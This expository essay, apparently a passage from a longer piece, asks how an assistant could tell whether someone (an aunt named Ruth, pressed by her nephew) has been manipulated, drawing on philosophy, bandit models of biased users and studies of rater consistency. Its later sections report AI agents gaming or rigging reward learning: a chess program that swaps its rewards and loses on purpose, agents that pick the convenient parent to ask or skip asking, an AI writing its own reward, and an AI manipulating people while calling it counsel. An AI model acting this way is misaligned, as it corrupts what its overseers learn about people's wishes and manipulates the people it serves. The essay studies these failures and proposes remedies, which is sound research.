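In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines a purer case than any experiment could ethically produce. Ann, a philosophy professor, works extremely hard because, after long reflection, she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests and publishes less. Their dean, who wants more output, secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy. She examines her new priorities, approves of them, and lives by them as steadily as Ann does.

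The two women are now equally consistent by any test. Mele argues that Ann governs her own life in this respect and Beth doesn't. Beth can't easily shed her new values, and she acquired them through a process that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. If Mele is right, examining how Beth's wants fit together today couldn't reveal the problem, which lies in how she got them.

Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view, that desires belong to a person who wholeheartedly identifies with them, wherever they came from. Beth's devotion to philosophy would then be fully hers, whatever one thinks of the dean. This view has some appeal, since nobody chooses their upbringing and many people have values that their parents instilled. But it would also make the nephew's influence on Ruth legitimate if he manipulated her so thoroughly that she identified with the desires he gave her.

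An assistant could learn little from Beth's choices about whether she had been manipulated, whichever side of this argument is right. An assistant that had known her before the brainwashing would notice the sudden change, but people also change suddenly after an illness or a religious conversion. One that met her a month later would see an unusually contented scholar.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a similar case in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. One proposed definition of an agent is something whose goals an observer can predict more easily than the steps it takes to reach them. Planted values don't have to make a person stupid or erratic, and Byrnes points out that someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them with ingenious plans and so meet this definition.

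Byrnes also doubts that asking people whether they were manipulated would help much. People tend to see a motive they are happy with as their own and describe whatever led to it as advice, but they are more inclined to say that somebody manipulated them if they are unhappy with it. Beth, for example, is delighted with her new life, so she might well thank the dean for his encouragement.

### When choices vary too little

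Too little variation in someone's choices could also be a sign of manipulation. In a comment under Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed that a manipulator steers someone into an action regardless of what the person wants. In Turner's example, a customer asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If the customer would end up with blue shoes whatever their tastes had been, the AI has probably manipulated them. A helpful AI would let different tastes lead to different shoes. Armstrong's 2017 test for an overridden person is similar, since it depends on whether the person's behaviour would change if their wants did.

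This account handles a fanatic, whose choices are consistent, better than counting how often choices flip does. On this account, Ruth's signature looks suspicious if she would have signed after an hour with her nephew whether she hated all risk or loved it. Her actual choices, however consistent, don't show what she would have done in either case.

Another commenter objected that a shop assistant who says "We only have blue shoes in stock" might be telling the truth. Every customer would then leave with blue shoes or none because of what the shop had. People also choose alike when one option is plainly best. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments, nearly everybody chose the better lottery every time, and no one had manipulated them. A further objection was that the observer has to imagine how the person would have chosen with other wants, and a skilled manipulator could interfere with that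 too. Turner replied that the idea was meant to help people think more clearly about manipulation, not to be a definition that nobody could get around.

The assistant has less to imagine if it looks at other people, who already have different wants. Suppose 60% of savers like Ruth choose the fund when they buy elsewhere, but all 20 of her nephew's customers chose it. If his customers were typical of those savers and he had no influence on them, the chance of this would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. This suggests that people's own wants matter less when they deal with him, perhaps because he wears them down or because the fund is the only product he sells. He may also attract only customers who had already decided to buy it.

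## Testing by changing the circumstances

So far, other people have arranged the circumstances in which Ruth chooses. Her nephew decides which evenings to visit, and the bank decides which letter to send. If the assistant arranged some of the circumstances itself, it could find out which ones her answers depend on.

### What acting adds to watching

Suppose a mouse in a maze always turns left, where it finds both cheese and a warm nest. A psychologist could watch it for a year without learning which of the two it wants. If the psychologist moved the nest to the right, a few more runs would probably settle the question. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves more generally that an observer who can freely change where each action leads needs only a small number of experiments to work out a person's reward function as fully as possible.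 The units stay unknown, and no experiment can rule out that the person wants nothing.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar result for people who usually, but not always, pick the better option. Their choices in sufficiently different environments reveal the rewards up to a constant.

These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they fix the planner in advance. Amin and Singh, for example, assume that the person always chooses optimally. If the assistant assumed this about Ruth and showed her both of the bank's letters, it would see her choose the fund over the deposit and then the deposit over the fund. Only reward functions that value the two equally would fit both choices, so the assistant would conclude that she doesn't care which she has. Experiments on her wants can mislead the assistant if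 it assumes the wrong planner, so it would do better to experiment on the planner too.

### A bias that watching cannot reveal

Biechy and colleagues studied this kind of experiment in a mathematical model where a user repeatedly picks one of several options. Option k succeeds with a probability μ(k) that the user doesn't know. In each round, the user draws one plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Under this rule, called Thompson sampling, the user mostly picks the option that looks best but sometimes tries another. After each round, the user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

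An unbiased user sees every result correctly, while a biased user misperceives some results but reasons perfectly from what they think they saw. The observer sees which options the user picks but not the results.

A fixed bias works the same way whatever the user believes. The user sees a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. To this user, option k seems to succeed at the rate

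ν(k) = u × μ(k) + v × (1 − μ(k))

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at the rates ν(k), if both start with the same beliefs. The proof is that, in any round, two users who have seen the same results so far hold the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick each option and then equally likely to see a success.

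In one simulation, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15, and four options had true success rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35%. The biased user behaved just like an unbiased user whose options succeeded 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. The bias can also be much worse. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 50% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70%. This user will come to favour the worse option, and their choices will look like those of a sensible person for whom it is better.

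So no method that uses only the choices can be right more than half the time about both users. An observer who starts 30% sure that the user is biased will still be 30% sure after a million choices. In simulations, three methods, including the best possible in theory, identified the biased user 50.0% of the time, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

An observer who also saw the results could tell the two users apart. The assistant has an advantage over the observer in the model because it can look up the fund's actual performance. Biechy and colleagues also suggest that watching many users who face the same options might reveal the true success rates, so that an observer would need to test only the few doubtful cases. But if the options could differ arbitrarily between users, an entire biased population could still look unbiased.

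### What a run of failures can expose

Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident the user is in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures. The chance of registering one is at most

C × (1 − m)^p

where m is the success rate they currently expect, C sets how easily they notice failures, and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects success half the time notices at most 25% of failures, and someone who expects it 90% of the time notices at most 1%.

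This can trap people, because each failure that the user sees as a success makes them more confident and so less likely to notice the next one. Because p is greater than 1, the chances of noticing each later failure add up to a finite total, so the user may never notice one. Biechy and colleagues prove that, as long as the user doesn't start out too optimistic about the alternatives, there is some probability ρ that they pick a worse option forever. If that option's success rate is Δ lower than the best one's, the expected loss after T rounds is at least ρ × Δ × T. An unbiased user's losses grow much more slowly, because the user eventually finds the best option. In a simulation with four options, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

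The observer can use the same mechanism as a test, by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose the user starts with a belief equivalent to having seen the option succeed A times and fail B times, so they expect it to succeed A/(A + B) of the time. After m forced failures, an unbiased user expects A/(A + B + m), while a biased user who has seen every failure as a success expects (A + m)/(A + B + m). If A is 5 and B is 1, both start at 83%, and after 16 forced failures the unbiased user expects 23% and the biased user 95%. The unbiased user will then almost certainly try another option, while the biased user will keep choosing the same one.

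The theorem puts a limit on the error. Let ε be the largest possible chance that the biased user ever notices a forced failure:

ε = C × B^p × [1/(A + B)^p + 1/(A + B + 1)^p + 1/(A + B + 2)^p + …]

If the observer wants to be wrong at most a fraction δ of the time, and ε is no more than δ/6, a finite number of forced failures is enough. The observer then calls the user biased if they pick the same option again, and unbiased otherwise. The condition on ε means that the user must already be confident in the option, so the test doesn't work on somebody who is still undecided.

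In simulations with A = 5 and B = 1, the test took 16 rounds to reach 95% accuracy, although the theorem guaranteed success only after 260. A gentler version never forced a choice and only made the option fail when the user picked it. This version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had about 10 failures instead of 16, because unbiased users soon stopped picking the option.

These figures are for an extreme bias, where the user had less than a 0.2% chance of noticing any forced failure. When the user had about an 8% chance of noticing the first forced failure, the gentler version still reached the target, in 34 rounds. When that chance was about 11%, the gentler version hadn't reached the target after 600 rounds, though the version that forced choices needed only 24.

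The same test can fail completely for a fixed bias. If v is 0, the user sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one. Biased and unbiased users then see every forced failure the same way, so their choices remain indistinguishable.

| | Fixed bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices only | Cannot reveal the bias | Nobody has proved whether it can |
| Forcing failures | Reveals nothing if v = 0; if v is larger it can help, but nobody has calculated how much | Reveals the bias if the user is confident enough at the start |

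A better test also needs a judge that can interpret the results. Biechy and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the records of users who had been through forced failures, and its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a user was biased were at most 68% accurate. Its confidence scores were more useful, at best ranking a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time. So the evidence was in the records, but the model set its yes-or-no threshold badly.

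### From bias to manipulation

The users in the model all want success and differ only in how they see the results. Nobody has manipulated them. The test could detect manipulation only if the manipulation changed how a person responds to something the observer can vary.

Suppose the nephew has taught Ruth to dismiss any bad news about the fund as scaremongering. The assistant could show her the fund's real losses and see whether her opinion changes. Some people dismiss all bad news about things they have already chosen, so the assistant would also have to show her bad news about something he has no stake in, such as her phone company. If she took the phone company's failings seriously but dismissed the fund's losses, his influence would be one possible explanation.

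If the nephew had instead persuaded her that a responsible aunt invests, she might take the losses seriously and sign anyway. Like Beth, the philosopher whom the dean brainwashed, she would respond to evidence as well as anyone. Giving her bad news would therefore be useless as a test, just as forced failures are for a fixed bias with v = 0.

The assistant also couldn't copy the method directly. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive with real people, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with evidence they can check. The assistant can therefore choose which true things to show Ruth, and when, but it can't invent a crash.

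### Checking the people who rate AI answers

People who rate chatbot replies have no obvious manipulator, but developers still need to know which of their answers mean anything. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- Repetition: the rater sees the same item again later. Very different scores suggest that there was no preference to report.
- Rewording: the rater sees the same question in different words. A change suggests that the rater put the preference together on the spot.
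- Reordering: the rater sees the same two replies in the opposite order. A change suggests that they are taking shortcuts.
- Related items: the rater judges several items that involve the same value, and the answers should fit together.

They applied the first two checks to existing data. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is hard to think of a preference that these scores could express. Another person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and scored the same request 0 when it was worded in different technical terms. Failing a check is quite common. Across three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

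Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency when they found that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They divided the variance of each rater's scores for one kind of harm, such as self-harm, by the variance they would expect in a random set of that rater's scores. Raters below the median on this ratio judged content to be 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. Leaving out the more variable raters therefore shifts the verdicts towards "harmful".

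A rater can have a high ratio without failing a repetition or rewording check. Someone who thinks that some questions about self-harm are dangerous and others are cries for help will score them far apart, perhaps because they have thought carefully about the difference. In a simulation that drew five raters for each prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when all the raters came from the steadier half, and for 11 when they all came from the more variable half. Since verdicts changed with either half, some of the changes may come from having a different panel rather than from removing bad answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained without the more variable raters would be any better.

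Passing the checks shows that a rater's answer is stable, but not that they understood the question as the developer meant it, or how they came to hold the view. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every time. So will someone whose employer has talked them into a firm opinion, just as Ruth's choices would be consistent if the nephew succeeded completely.

Ruth can also use the advice of Ghafouri and colleagues, who recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, preferably in a different session, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each rater. The two wordings must ask for the same thing. For example, "Is this response accurate and complete?" can't serve as a rewording of "Is this response accurate?" because it adds a requirement.

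### A test for Ruth

Suppose the assistant can ask Ruth about the fund on several evenings, with other questions in between, and that none of her answers moves any money until the test is over. She has agreed to occasional check questions, and the assistant has promised to explain them afterwards. It uses five situations:

1. Ruth is alone, and the fund on offer is the one her nephew sells.
2. Her sister, who earns nothing from the sale, sits beside her.
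3. Her nephew sits beside her.
4. Her nephew sits beside her, but she would buy the same fund directly from the bank, which pays him no commission.
5. She is alone again, a month after his last visit.

She answers twice in each situation, once after each letter. A coin decides which letter comes first, and the assistant tells her so. If she didn't know this, she might reasonably infer something from the bank's decision to mention the losing year. A lottery also picks the evenings from those when each companion is free, because the nephew would prefer evenings when she is tired or sad.

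Her ten answers could form several patterns:

| When Ruth chooses the fund | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|
| After one letter only, whoever is there | The wording sways her |
| Whenever anybody sits beside her | She finds it hard to refuse, or company gives her confidence |
| Whenever her nephew is there, whoever sells the fund | She trusts him or wants to please him |
| Only when her nephew is there and would earn the commission | He is influencing her in his own interest |
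| Always | She wants the fund, or he has won her over completely |

The fourth pattern is the one to look for. Comparing one evening alone with one evening beside him gives weak evidence, because someone who says yes or no at random with equal odds will flip towards him 25% of the time. The longer test is much less likely to give a false alarm. Suppose company makes no difference to Ruth, and her answers are independent, with a fixed chance of yes for each letter. The chance of two yeses in the third situation and eight noes elsewhere is then at most (0.2 × 0.8⁴)², or about 0.7%, whatever those chances are. So the assistant no longer needs to know her usual flip rate. Not knowing it was the main obstacle when the assistant could only count her flips.

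The pattern can have innocent causes other than chance. Ruth might know about the commission and want her nephew to have it. Or he might sincerely recommend the fund he knows best, and his effect on her might fade after a few days. Suppose that all the innocent causes, including chance, together produce the pattern in 2% of people whom nobody has manipulated, and that 40% of manipulated people show it. These are the figures used earlier for a flip on an easy question, so the likelihood ratio is again 20 and the assistant's initial 5% rises to about 51%.

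Both percentages are guesses, and the 2% matters more. It rests on the assumption that few relatives have a harmless effect this specific. If 10% of unmanipulated people showed the pattern, the ratio would be 4 and the probability only about 17%. The bank could replace the 2% with a measured figure by running the test on volunteers whose relatives have only a token interest in the sale. The 40% would be much harder to measure, because someone would first have to find people whom a relative had certainly manipulated.

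Repeating the whole test would almost rule out chance, but not lasting innocent causes such as an aunt's fondness. If such causes account for 1.3 of the 2 percentage points, the ratio can't rise above about 31, or the probability of manipulation above about 62%, even if every manipulated person who shows the pattern once shows it again. A negative result is weaker evidence. If Ruth doesn't show the pattern, the probability falls only from 5% to about 3%, because on these figures 60% of manipulated people don't show it either.

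At 51%, the nephew is almost as likely to be innocent as not, so the assistant shouldn't accuse him. It could tell Ruth about the commission and ask her again. If she then declines, even with him beside her, she had been missing a fact that mattered to her. If she says she is happy for him to earn it, her signature looks more like a gift to him. But she may say so only because he is listening, so the assistant should let her answer in private, as a lawyer would.

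### When the test changes the answer

An assistant that chooses Ruth's circumstances is also influencing her. Its influence could in one way be worse than the nephew's, because it both asks the questions and acts on the answers.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants as many points as possible will ask the mother, and so chooses what to want instead of learning it. Even if asking the mother took away a point under either career, the child would still ask her, because 9 is more than 1.

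Ruth's companions are like the parents. If her assistant scored more for satisfying a wish for the fund than a wish for the deposit, it would score best by asking her while her nephew was there.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to learn, but the agent may still manipulate the process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded when its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards, so that it earns points when its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, since losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for an uninfluenceable process, a stronger condition in which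 the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect.

In a small simulated version of the career example, agents with a riggable process behaved badly in other ways. One knew that the mother would say "banker" but still made a pointless trip to ask her, because only her actual answer counted. Another knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it asked neither of them and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own scoring, which still gave each career a 50% chance of being right, but −0.1 by the correct standard. An assistant that expected Ruth to refuse the fund might similarly never ask her.

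Their remedy is to define the target by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An AI told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise what that person would have written had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by writing the reward itself. For Ruth, the equivalent is to choose the evenings, companions and letters by lottery before the test begins, and to prevent the assistant from changing them after it sees her first answers.

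This stops the assistant from choosing the convenient parent, but the designers still have to choose one. In the simulation, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct by definition. A fixed schedule for Ruth likewise doesn't settle whether to act on the answers she gives alone or the ones she gives in company.

The questions can also affect her even if their schedule is fixed. After ten questions about the fund, she may have thought about it more than she wanted to, and one about the commission may make her suspicious of a well-meaning nephew. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* warns that an AI can shape even the higher-level preferences people endorse, such as a wish to stop procrastinating, by choosing what to ask them. It suggests learning from data the AI couldn't have influenced, such as a person's behaviour over the past year.

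The assistant could check the test against last year's records. If Ruth turned down similar funds before the assistant started asking questions, it can't have caused those refusals. Her nephew or her late husband could still have influenced them, though, and her wishes may have changed since. The records also have the same limits as watching her choices, since nobody varied the circumstances on purpose. The assistant has to choose between a test that influences Ruth somewhat and records that may not answer the question.

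Steven Byrnes doubts that there is a principled line between acceptable influence and manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses a proposal to penalise an AI for any change in people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that telling people true facts can change what they want. Under that rule, the assistant would have to keep quiet about the commission because the news might change Ruth's mind.

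Another proposal is that the AI should give people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits most people's intuitions quite well but would make the AI a poor teacher, since explaining something difficult requires caring whether the other person understands it. This objection matters less for a test. The assistant can record Ruth's answers without teaching her anything, and its designers can make sure that it gains nothing from any particular result. It would be teaching her only when it explained the commission, and then it should care whether she understands but not whether she signs.

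Byrnes has another objection that is harder to answer. The better an AI can predict people, the less sense it makes to say that it leaves a decision up to them. An assistant that knew exactly how Ruth would react to each question would be choosing her reaction whenever it chose a question. Today's assistants can't predict her that well, and picking the question by lottery removes some of the choice, but somebody still has to write the questions in the lottery.

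Byrnes also points out that people who are good at swaying others usually see this as counsel or inspiration, and expects that an AI with a goal of its own would do the same. A bank's assistant that earns the bank money when customers buy funds could be in this position. Ruth would have as much reason to ask who designed its questions as to ask who was paying her nephew.
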